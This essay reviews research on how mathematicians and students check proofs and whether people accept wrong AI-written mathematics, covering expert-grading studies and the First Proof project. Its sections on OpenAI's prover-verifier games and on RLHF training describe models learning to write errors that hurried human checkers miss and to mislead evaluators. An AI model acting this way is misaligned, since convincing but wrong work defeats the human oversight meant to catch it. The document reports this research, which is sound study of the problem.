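Scholze wanted a machine check partly because, as far as he knew, no study group had worked through his proof. Working through a proof involves several kinds of checking, and a short argument can show most of them. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, discuss this attempt to prove that there is no largest prime number:

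1. Suppose there is a largest prime, N.
2. Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to N and add 1. Call the result M.
3. No number from 2 to N divides M.
4. Therefore M is prime.
5. M is larger than N, which contradicts line 1.

### Structure, reasons and examples

An experienced reader usually looks at the structure first. In a proof by contradiction, for example, the reader checks that the argument starts by assuming the theorem is false and ends in a contradiction. If it does, the proof works as long as the steps in between are valid. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, call this structure a proof framework, the part an author can write without knowing what all the terms mean. A reader who skips it may check every line and miss that the argument proves a different theorem.

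The reader next checks what justifies each line. Line 3 holds because dividing M by any number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of 1. Line 4 is harder to check, but an example helps. If N is 5, then M is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 121. No number from 2 to 5 divides 121, but it isn't prime, because it equals 11 × 11. DeDeo and Duede therefore count line 4 as an error. The correct proof claims only that some prime divides M, and that this prime must be larger than N.

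A more generous reader can justify line 4. By line 1, no prime is larger than N. If M were not prime, some smaller prime would divide it, and that prime would be N or less, which line 3 rules out. So M is prime, given line 1, and the example of 121 is no objection because 5 is not the largest prime. The two readers agree about the theorem and every calculation, but disagree about whether the author may leave this argument unwritten.

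Examples can help a reader understand what a theorem says. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem that if a and d have no common factor, infinitely many primes leave remainder a when divided by d. With a = 1 and d = 4, the list begins 5, 13, 17, 29, 37. With a = 2 and d = 4, which share the factor 2, the only such prime is 2 itself, which shows why the condition is needed. According to research the paper summarizes, expert readers test claims on examples like this, while novices often reason only in the abstract. In the paper's own study of 16 people, those who could run a proof on chosen numbers answered comprehension questions better than those who had the proof and a chatbot. The study measured understanding and did not test whether examples also help readers catch errors.

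Readers also take a good deal on trust, including the earlier theorems that a research proof cites. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011), in *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians about published proofs and identified three strategies. The mathematicians sometimes read line by line. They also read in modules, treating a block of the argument as a unit, and relied on the authority of others who had read the proof.

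### What happens when researchers watch people read

Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four short arguments, written by other students, for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. One was a proof, which used the facts that a number that isn't a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 and that the square of either is one more than a multiple of 3. Another proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n², and a third was full of errors.

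The fourth, which Selden and Selden named "The Gap", is the most instructive. Its argument is that n² = 3x for some whole number x, so n × n = 3x, and thus 3 divides n. Every line is true, but nothing in the argument supports the last one. Changing the 3 to a 4 reveals this, because the same argument would then show that if 4 divides n², 4 divides n, which is false for n = 2. Testing examples wouldn't reveal it, since the theorem is true. The missing reason has to use the fact that 3 is prime.

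About 46% of the students' first judgments were right, roughly what guessing would give. By the end of the interviews, after the researchers had prompted them to reconsider, 81% were right. But three of the four arguments were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%. Selden and Selden concluded that students focus on surface features. Most of the students spent a long time on a muddled line of algebra in the argument full of errors and did not seem to notice that nothing later depended on it.

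The study was small, with eight students and one theorem, and the paper describes it as exploratory. The paper also contrasts the students with mathematicians and says that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about which arguments are proofs, but the study did not test any mathematicians.

In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. When a step wasn't obvious, they sometimes wrote a rigorous proof of it, sometimes relied on an informal argument, and sometimes tried examples. Their practice also depended on the branch of mathematics and on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof. The sample was small, and readers may be more careful when talking to an interviewer than when alone, but the study shows that experts use non-deductive evidence even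 when their only task is to judge whether a proof is valid.

Eye-tracking avoids some of the problems of asking people how they read proofs. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 beginning undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short arguments. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often than the students, as one would expect if they were looking for the unstated reason connecting those lines. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians also disagreed about whether some of the arguments were valid.

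Inglis and Alcock doubted that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely, because the first pass through a proof took about half of the total reading time on average. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) replied that an average can hide a common habit, and concluded from the same eye-movement recordings that mathematicians often did skim first. The dispute depends partly on how quick a first pass has to be to count as skimming. Eye movements alone can't settle it, because they show where people look but not what they are checking.

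### Mathematicians who disagree about one page of calculus

Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) put the supposed agreement to a larger test in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*. They asked 109 research mathematicians about a single argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x, the natural logarithm. In essence it runs like this:

1. For any power k except −1, the area under the curve t^k between t = 1 and t = x is (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1).
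2. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x.
3. As k approaches −1, the curve t^k approaches the curve 1/t.
4. So the area under 1/t between 1 and x is ln x.

The doubtful step is line 4, which assumes that if the curves approach a limit, the areas under them approach the area under that limit. This can fail. For example, a spike of height n over the interval from 0 to 1/n always has area 1, but as n grows, the height at any fixed point above 0 eventually drops to 0 and stays there. The assumption holds here because the curves approach 1/t uniformly between 1 and x, but the proof leaves out this justification.

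About 27% of the mathematicians judged the argument valid, and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident. Most who accepted it kept their verdict after the researchers showed them the objection. This suggests that they thought the author was entitled to leave the gap, rather than simply overlooked it.

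This was one argument with one particular kind of gap, so the result doesn't show that mathematicians disagree this much about proofs in general. In *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong agreement about the ones that used standard methods. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might judge these differently. Together, the two studies suggest that experts mostly agree about ordinary proofs but disagree about how much an author may leave out. This makes the false acceptance rate hard to measure in borderline cases, because experts don't agree on whether the proof is wrong.

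### Does the author's name matter?

Selden and Selden thought mathematicians try to set an author's reputation aside when reading a proof. They wrote that a mathematician may believe a theorem because a well-known colleague claims it, but still read the proof as if the theorem were in doubt.

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) tested whether naming an argument's author makes it more persuasive. One of the arguments was for the unproved claim that the decimal digits of π contain a million sevens in a row. The reasoning was that the digits appear to behave randomly, and an endless random sequence would almost certainly contain such a run. Some participants learned that the argument came from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, and others saw it without a name. Both students and research mathematicians found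 it more persuasive with his name on it.

Across three experiments, the effect of an author's name appeared in some situations but not in others. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest this is because a name matters only when the reader is already uncertain about the argument. Gowers's name would therefore not influence a reader who can see that every step follows.

Giving weight to an author's reputation may be reasonable. Gowers knows a great deal about numbers, so his finding a heuristic argument convincing is some evidence for it. The experiments also measured how persuasive people found an argument, not whether they would certify a proof. But if the explanation is right, reputation has the most influence at the steps a reader finds hard, which is where a referee's independent judgment is most useful.

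### The puzzle of long proofs

If a reader judges each step of a 100-step proof correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, the chance that all 100 judgments are right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, calculates that the chance is under 14% for 200 steps and under 2% for 400. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, trace the argument to David Hume. They add that even with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Yet mathematicians are nearly certain of theorems whose formal proofs take many thousands of steps.

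A second reader helps, but may not be enough for a long proof. If two readers each misjudge 1% of steps, independently of each other, they both misjudge a given step only once in 10,000 times. The chance that they never misjudge the same step is then 99% for a 100-step proof, but only 37% for a 10,000-step proof.

*Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami, 2020) examines the view of some philosophers and mathematicians that, because people are fallible, proof has an error rate like any other method, and some methods that prove nothing may be at least as reliable. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is a good candidate. A number that isn't prime passes one round of the test at most a quarter of the time, so it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a trillion. No human referee has shown anything like that reliability, although few theorems have such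 a test.

The 37% is only the chance of a flawless check, which is lower than the chance that the theorem is true or that the proof can be repaired. The 1% figure is illustrative, not measured. The calculation also assumes that each step has only the previous one to support it.

### Avigad's answer

Avigad defends what philosophers call the standard view, that an informal proof is correct only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. This view makes it harder to explain how readers can judge proofs reliably, since one bad step invalidates a formal proof. Avigad argues that mathematicians organize their work so that a reader can judge it without inspecting every step. He compares this to reading *Pride and Prejudice*. A reader can say reliably what the characters wanted but not how often the letter "p" occurs, and judging a proof needs to be more like the first task.

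Splitting a proof into lemmas, which are smaller results with their own statements and proofs, can reduce what the reader has to check. Once readers have checked a lemma, they can use its statement and forget the details of its proof. An error inside a lemma can often be repaired without changing the rest of the proof.

Another strategy is to make errors easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jon Borwein showed a computer algebra system giving a negative total for a sum of nonnegative terms. Borwein counted this in the program's favour, because nobody would believe the answer. Mathematicians get a similar benefit by stating lemmas as generally as they can, which invites readers to look for counterexamples, and by keeping a stock of awkward examples to try.

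A competent algebraist will stop immediately if a proof applies the rule (ab)² = a²b² to ways of rearranging three cards, because they know a counterexample. The rule holds for ordinary numbers, but let a swap the first two cards and b swap the last two. Doing either swap twice restores the original order, so a²b² changes nothing. Doing one swap and then the other moves all three cards round by one place, and doing that twice does not restore the order.

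Avigad's remaining strategy is redundancy. If there are three independent ways to establish a step and each has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. Mathematicians often have several ways. For example, they have published more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers.

Avigad's account is a believable description of good practice, but he presents it as a first step and does not measure how much each strategy lowers the error rate. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, a reply to his paper, praises the argument but objects that the strategies fit rival accounts of correctness equally well. That objection affects the standard view more than the puzzle, because if modules and multiple routes make errors rarer or easier to find, they do so whichever philosophy of proof is right.

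### Belief in a network of claims

Viteri and DeDeo start from the fact that most proofs are networks, in which a claim may depend on several earlier claims and support several later ones. In their account, a reader's belief spreads through this network both forwards and backwards. Deduction spreads it forwards, from axioms to theorem. It spreads backwards through what they call abduction, in which a reader who is confident of a conclusion becomes more confident of the claims that lead to it.

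In their model, each claim is either believed or not at any moment. The simulated reader keeps returning to claims and comparing each with its neighbours, the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. If most neighbours disagree with the current verdict, the reader switches. Otherwise the reader switches only occasionally, with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^D),

where ε is the error rate of a single link and D is the number of neighbours that agree minus the number that disagree. With ε = 1% and a single neighbour that agrees, the reader abandons the claim once in 100 looks. With three that agree, it is about once in 970,000. If two agree and two disagree, D is zero and the reader tosses a coin. The share of the time that the reader believes a claim counts as the degree of belief in it.

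They ran this on 48 formal proofs from the proof assistant Coq and on five human texts. The table compares some of their results, at a 1% error rate, with the chance that a simple chain of the same length has no error.

| Proof | Claims in the network | Chain with no error | Belief in the theorem in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent proof in group theory | 61 | 54% | 95.1% |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 24% | 94.1% |
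| Herstein, *Topics in Algebra* | 280 | 6% | 95.7% |
| Euclid's *Elements*, Greek text | 475 | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| Four-colour theorem in Coq | 12,407 | practically zero | 98.9% |

Influence along any one path fades exponentially with the path's length, but in a well-connected network the number of paths grows with length, possibly also exponentially. When this growth makes up for the fading, belief spreads through the whole proof. Viteri and DeDeo call the sudden jump from doubt to near-certainty an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with freezing water. It cannot happen in a simple chain, and it also depends on a balance between forward and backward links. If the backward links are much stronger, belief in the whole proof depends on the reader's opinion of the conclusion, and even good axioms can't overcome a doubt about it.

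Groups of tightly linked claims limit how far confidence or doubt spreads through a proof, so a reader can become sure of one part while still doubting another. This supports Avigad's point about lemmas.

### Evidence or only confidence?

The model explains how a fallible reader could become certain, but its results don't depend on whether the claims are true, because the simulated reader considers only whether neighbouring verdicts agree. Viteri and DeDeo usually start the reader with a mild bias towards belief, set at 75% in some runs. The switching rule works the same way for belief and disbelief, so a reader who started with an equally strong bias towards disbelief would become just as certain that the claims were false.

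This is a practical problem because the connections between steps that keep a reader from rejecting a sound proof by mistake also keep the reader from rejecting an error. A wrong proof by a competent author usually has one bad step surrounded by good ones. In the model, a reader who believes a claim and its three neighbours abandons the claim about once in 970,000 looks, whether it is true or false.

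Agreement between claims is evidence that they are correct if they would be less likely to agree were one of them wrong. A referee's acceptance of a proof is evidence because a referee is less likely to accept a wrong proof. Testing a formula on a case with a known answer is a good check because a wrong formula would probably give a different answer. But a reader who becomes surer of a lemma because the theorem must be true, and then surer of the theorem because of the lemma, has not checked either one. Suppose a reader is 75% confident in a theorem, which is odds of 3 to 1, and finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are now 12 to 1, or 92%. If the reader becomes surer of the lemma as a result, and then treats the lemma as new support for the theorem, the same evidence is counted twice and the odds rise to 48 to 1, or 98%, although the reader has learned nothing new.

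Avigad's redundancy also depends on independence, because his figure of one in 64 assumes three routes that fail separately. If all three rely on the same lemma, and that lemma has a 25% chance of being false, three routes are no safer than one. Similarly, approval from five colleagues is much stronger evidence if each worked through the proof than if each only heard that the others had. Reasoning by analogy, which Avigad also recommends, is risky for a related reason. Voevodsky found that readers had accepted his false theorem because its proof resembled correct ones.

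In an earlier version of their paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), Viteri and DeDeo say that their results describe mathematical practice and do not show that the resulting beliefs are justified. A flawed theorem may have many reasonable-looking consequences, and mathematicians could then come to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". Viteri and DeDeo suggest that fatal errors might give a proof a network shape that prevents the jump to certainty. Testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs to compare with the valid ones, but their data included only proofs that mathematicians already accepted.

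## Experiments on whether people accept wrong AI-written mathematics

To measure a false acceptance rate, researchers have to show people wrong mathematics and record whether they accept it. Viteri and DeDeo had no invalid proofs, so they could not measure this rate. Few studies of AI-written mathematics do. Some of them ask people about final answers, such as a number. Others use full proofs or worked solutions, which show the calculation behind an answer.

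### A pilot study of final answers

*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's belief in AI answers with whether those answers were correct. The 23 participants came from an international campus in Germany. All of them used ChatGPT, and 14 were students. They answered four problems, none of which asked for a proof.

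| Problem | Believed the answer was correct | Actually correct | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20% of 150 | 100% | 90.5% | 9.5 points |
| Decide whether a triangle has a right angle | 93.8% | 81.0% | 12.8 points |
| Find the probability of two dependent draws | 88.2% | 66.7% | 21.5 points |
| Choose the most profitable production plan | 93.8% | 13.0% | 80.8 points |

The gap appears to grow with difficulty and looks alarming in the last row, but another table in the same paper reports that 95.2% answered the first problem correctly and 47.8% the fourth, which would make the gaps 4.8 and 46.0 points. The 47.8% is 11 of 23 people, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 27% to 69%.

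The comparison is also doubtful because the belief column is meant to cover only people who consulted ChatGPT, while the correctness column covers everyone who answered. If 10 of the 23 consulted ChatGPT, got the right answer and believed it, and the other 13 worked alone and got it wrong, belief would be 100% and correctness 43%. There would be a 57-point gap even though nobody had trusted a wrong AI answer.

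Even the belief column probably mixes the two groups. In a sample this small, 93.8% must be 15 out of 16 people, but the paper counts either 12 or 14 people who consulted ChatGPT on the fourth problem. Only one person consulted it on the first problem, yet the paper reports that 90.9% of those who did could prove the answer.

The fourth problem shows how a wrong answer can seem reasonable. A factory can make at most 100 units. Product A earns 50 per unit and product B earns 30, and the output of B can exceed the output of A by at most 20. The best plan is to make 100 units of A, for a profit of 5,000. Many participants chose 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600. Huemmer and colleagues suggest that people misread the limit on B as a requirement or preferred to make both products. Replacing one unit of B with one of A adds 20 to the profit, so a single comparison would have revealed the mistake.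 The study doesn't establish whether the popular wrong answer came from ChatGPT or from the participants.

The participants did not trust AI uncritically in general. When asked about complex problems, only 4.5% thought all AI results were correct, and 54.5% thought only some were. The pilot included no statistical tests, and the gaps it found are too unreliable to use as estimates of overtrust.

### Experts who grade full proofs

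*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides much better data on full proofs. Thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs that six AI models had written for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked 43% of the proofs correct.

The corpus also shows why studies of final answers can't replace studies of proofs. On one set of problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its score when the judges required a valid proof as well as the right answer, but OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. A user who checked only o3's final answers against a key would have accepted many invalid arguments.

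Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. The paper uses this figure as the human baseline for accuracy, but it measures agreement, and two judges can agree on a wrong verdict. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives an error rate p of about 5%, which covers both wrong proofs that judges accepted and correct proofs that they rejected. However, the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from errors one judge had overlooked, so the mistakes were mainly false acceptances.

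A rough false acceptance rate, α, follows if all the disagreements arose that way. Two judges then disagree only when the proof is wrong and exactly one of them catches the error. With 57% of proofs wrong,

0.57 × 2α(1 − α) = 0.096

and α is about 9%. Out of 1,000 such proofs, a judge who accepts every correct one would accept 430 correct proofs and 53 wrong ones, so about one accepted proof in nine would be wrong. The real rate may be higher, because a well-hidden error is likely to fool both judges, and the calculation then counts their shared mistake as agreement.

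These judges also had more help than most readers. They had the official solution when one was available and could decline proofs outside their expertise. After the first few hundred proofs, they saw an AI-written summary that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. They still missed errors in competition proofs, which are far shorter than most research papers.

Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026), in *LemmaBench*, moved closer to research by taking lemmas from new papers, adding the definitions each one needed, and asking AI models for proofs in numbered steps. An AI judge marked the proofs first, and mathematicians who review for journals then examined 44 of them. Of the proofs the judge had passed, the mathematicians upheld 83% for GPT-5, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a person had relied on the AI judge, between one in six and one in three of the proofs they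 accepted would have been wrong, depending on the model. These figures measure the AI judge against the mathematicians' verdicts, so they give no error rate for the mathematicians. The proofs date from September 2025, and the paper has no expert scores for its two 2026 batches.

In another study, *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), ten mathematicians judged research-level proofs from several AI systems without knowing which system had written which. The proofs were for the first batch of ten problems from the First Proof project, which the project had left ungraded. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organizers treated that round as an informal experiment and designed the next one as a graded benchmark. In *RMA*, at least three mathematicians judged the proofs for each problem. They saw the proofs in random order, with instructions to disregard writing style, length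 and any guess about the source.

A proof counted as correct or incorrect only if every assigned expert agreed.

| System | All experts said correct | No unanimous verdict | All experts said incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Aletheia (6 proofs released) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |

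The experts unanimously rejected all 20 proofs from the two deep-research tools, which are general assistants for searching and summarizing literature. At least three experts judged each proof. Fluent prose alone was evidently not enough to convince them that a proof was correct.

The experts disagreed more often about the better proofs, failing to reach a unanimous verdict on 6 of the 26 from the three strongest systems but only 1 of the 30 from the others. A split verdict may mean that someone missed an error, or that the experts differed over how large a gap an author may leave, as mathematicians did over the one-page argument about the integral of 1/x. We can't tell which from the study, because its only standard of correctness was the experts' own verdict. Zhao and colleagues were also testing a system they had built, although hiding the names limits how much this could have influenced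 the grades.

### Students who check AI-written work

The clearest classroom result points to caution among students rather than overtrust. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students asked ChatGPT or Gemini to solve a physics problem and then judged the worked solution. The researchers found all 20 solutions correct, but no student accepted one as valid after the first reading. Twelve had trouble following the mathematics, mainly in tracing the intermediate steps. Those who had already solved all or part of the problem themselves could examine both the physics and the mathematics.

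This is evidence against the idea that students believe whatever a chatbot writes. But every solution was correct, so the study measured how often students accept correct work. The same students might have been just as slow to accept a wrong solution, or they might have accepted it because its steps were easier to follow.

Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas (2025), in *Gen AI in Proof-Based Math Courses*, studied students who could use Microsoft Copilot in three online courses on abstract algebra and topology. They collected 19 survey responses from 17 students and interviewed four. Eight of the 19 responses reported no use of AI for coursework. Most who used it found it better for looking up definitions and concepts than for proving things, and one student described working with its proofs as "more like debugging code than writing a proof".

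The same student said that Copilot made mistakes no human would make, and that they were very obvious. That may be true of many of them, but students can only report the mistakes they noticed. A student who overlooks half of the errors may conclude from the other half that errors are easy to find. The course pages had also urged students to be very cautious with Copilot, and only about 29% of the invited students replied.

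In a larger classroom experiment, reported in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some students in a discrete mathematics course early access to a chatbot and an AI tutor that commented on their own proofs. Among 148 students, those with access averaged 99.6% on the next two homework assignments, compared with 96.6% for the rest, but their exam scores were not significantly different. Some of the 19 students interviewed worried about relying on the tutor too much. Nobody in the experiment was asked to judge an AI-written proof, so the results are more relevant to learning than to whether people accept wrong proofs.

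Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked 2,389 comments that GPT-4 had written on answers to a practice statistics exam. About 7% contained errors or could mislead a beginner, even though the lecturers had given GPT-4 the correct solutions. The researchers found these errors themselves and did not report how many the 70 students noticed.

### OpenAI's experiment with hurried readers

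One earlier project did test people on wrong AI-written solutions. In the 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether people with little time could tell if a model's worked solutions to grade-school word problems were correct.

OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became harder to check. They reported that hurried readers made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimized solutions as when checking less optimized ones.

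The proposed remedy was a training game with three roles:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model in a "helpful" role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The same kind of model in a "sneaky" role earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

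As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. This suggests that developers can train a model to write mathematics that people check more reliably. It also shows that a model can learn to write errors that people miss, even when it is trained only against a small verifier. The helpful model wrote more clearly but solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone.

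Later in 2024, Wen and colleagues found a similar effect outside mathematics, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval, a common way to make chatbots more useful, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers. The training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks. The models became more convincing but not more often correct, although nobody had trained them to deceive.

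Later studies of AI-written mathematics have used harder problems and expert judges. The Open Proof Corpus, LemmaBench and the First Proof comparison were designed to grade AI systems. They did not vary how much time readers had, so they can't show whether the effect of time pressure seen with school arithmetic also occurs with research proofs.

### Fluent text, the AI label, and lack of time or skill

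Readers might accept a wrong AI proof because it is well written, because they know an AI system wrote it, or because they lack the time or skill to check it. These causes need different remedies, since clearer warnings won't help a reader who cannot follow the argument, and extra time may not help someone who sees no reason to check it.

One argument is that polished AI prose removes the clues readers use to judge whether a human paper is reliable. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes these clues as a "smell" that experienced mathematicians notice before checking any steps. Human authors with poor intuition usually make enough superficial mistakes to arouse suspicion.

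In the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of these. Zhao and colleagues add that research-level AI proofs often fail by omission, for example by leaving a key lemma unproved. Omissions are hard to notice because every sentence in the proof may be true.

Existing experiments don't separate the effect of fluent writing from the effect of well-hidden errors. OpenAI's sneaky solutions may have fooled people because they were better written, because their errors were subtler, or both. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to keep the same error and change only the prose around it.

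There is even less evidence on how readers respond to being told that an AI system wrote a proof. Those who think of computers as reliable calculators may read it less carefully, while those who have heard about chatbots' mistakes may read it more carefully. The experiments with Gowers's name showed that a human author's reputation can make an argument more persuasive, but they don't show whether an AI label would make it more or less persuasive. The physics students were cautious about solutions they knew came from a chatbot, but no comparison group believed a teacher had written them. Zhao and colleagues hid the names of the systems, but their mathematicians knew that every proof came from an AI system.

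Lack of time or skill is the best-supported explanation for why people accept wrong AI-written mathematics. OpenAI's readers were short of time, and they did worse as the solutions became harder to follow. The physics students who couldn't follow the mathematics had no good way to judge it. In Huemmer's pilot, 86% of participants said they could verify an AI answer to a simple problem, but only 59% said so for a complex one. These figures are self-reported, and people who overrate their ability are probably most at risk of accepting a wrong answer.

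Skilled readers accept wrong mathematics less often, but the Olympiad-trained judges still overlooked errors. None of the expert studies compared readers' stated confidence with how often they were right, so it is unknown whether the judges' false acceptances were overtrust.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned mathematicians to judge flawed AI proofs and flawed human ones without knowing which were which. Each existing study lacks something this comparison needs.

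| Study | Material | Judges | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huemmer and colleagues | Final answers | 23 people on one campus | Results for each person's own use of AI |
| *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* | Worked solutions | 20 students | Wrong solutions |
| Klawa and colleagues | Students' experience with AI proofs and explanations | 17 students | Any test of their judgment |
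| Dekoninck and colleagues | Full proofs | 13 Olympiad-level judges | Human-written proofs, and a standard independent of the judges |
| Peyronnet and colleagues | Full proofs | About a dozen mathematicians | Human-written proofs, and a check on the mathematicians |
| Zhao and colleagues | Full proofs | 10 mathematicians | Human-written proofs, and a standard independent of the judges |

*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) used the design closest to a test of overtrust. Graders of a university algorithms exam marked answers from two OpenAI models without knowing whether a student or an AI system had written them. The purpose was to see how well the models did. To measure overtrust with the same design, a second panel would have to identify the wrong answers and compare how often the graders had passed those from students and those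 from the models.

A full experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose theorems of similar difficulty and collect a human proof and an AI proof of each, some correct and some flawed.
2. Have a separate panel, with no time limit, identify the exact error in each flawed proof. Use a proof assistant to confirm as many of the correct ones as possible.
3. Rewrite half of the proofs from each source in a common style, and check that the rewriting has not repaired or added errors.
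4. Randomly assign the proofs to mathematicians, so that nobody sees the same theorem twice. Tell some readers that the author is human, tell others that it is an AI system, and tell the rest nothing.
5. Give some readers a short time limit and others as long as they want.
6. Ask each reader for a verdict, a percentage confidence and the location of any error.

Researchers would compare original with rewritten proofs to measure the effect of style, the labels to measure the effect of the supposed author, and the time limits to measure the effect of time pressure. Because some labels would be false, they would need ethical approval and would have to tell participants the truth afterwards. They would use the correct proofs to identify readers who reject everything, and the confidence ratings to distinguish overtrust from ordinary mistakes.

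Readers may still guess the source. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cited. The citations in separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs, and the difference persisted when the researchers changed the prompts. Rewriting the prose would not remove a difference in structure, so the experiment should also ask readers who they think wrote each proof and compare the results for right and wrong guesses.

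Choosing the flawed proofs is a harder problem. Researchers who use naturally occurring errors are limited to those someone has already found, which are probably easier to find than average. Planting errors in correct proofs avoids this, but those errors may not resemble the ones that people and AI systems make. An experiment that used both kinds could check whether they give similar results.

Recruiting enough mathematicians is feasible. If they accept 20% of flawed human proofs and 30% of flawed AI ones, the study would need about 290 judgments of flawed proofs from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would require about 100 mathematicians, each judging six flawed proofs and six correct ones. The study would need somewhat more because judgments by the same reader, or of the same proof, tend to be alike, and more still to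 test style, labels and time limits as well. Inglis and colleagues recruited 109 mathematicians, but only to judge a single page of calculus, while twelve research-level proofs could take each participant several days.

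## AI-written proofs in mathematical research and peer review

Mathematicians could not wait for such an experiment. During 2026, they had to decide which of the AI companies' research-level proofs deserved their time.

### Good writing as a clue

In the past, the writing often helped referees judge a proof. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians were also terrible mathematical writers who emphasized the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. Referees can no longer set aside bad proofs after a page or two.

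In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describes two typical errors in AI-written proofs. AI systems cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or they make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, where it is easy to miss. An elementary example of the first error would be to cite the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, then apply it to 1/x for 0 < x < 1. That interval is not closed, and the function has no maximum on it. Many students would catch this, but when the cited theorem comes from a specialist paper, the reader has to find the paper and check that the proof meets the theorem's conditions.

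A correct AI proof can also be clumsy, so clumsiness is not a reliable sign of error. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of Lean proofs with Mathlib. Lean had accepted the OpenAI proofs as correct, but many used intermediate claims poorly. A useful intermediate claim shortens a proof because the author proves it once and uses it several times. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

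### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof to find out whether AI systems could help with real research. They chose ten lemmas from papers they had written but not released, so that a model could not find the proofs online. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, they posted the problems on 5 February 2026 and revealed their own solutions on 14 February. The rules did not allow human mathematical help.

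The precautions were not perfect. A nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed, and an archived copy of a team member's website contained a proof sketch for the first, though the models still failed to complete the sketch.

In the team's own tests, publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI used an unreleased model and initially thought six of its ten proofs were probably right. Within a week, the company had changed its mind about problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, as it reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI had initially accepted the wrong proof even though its staff had selected the best of several attempts at some problems, consulted experts, and had the model and ChatGPT exchange messages to verify the work.

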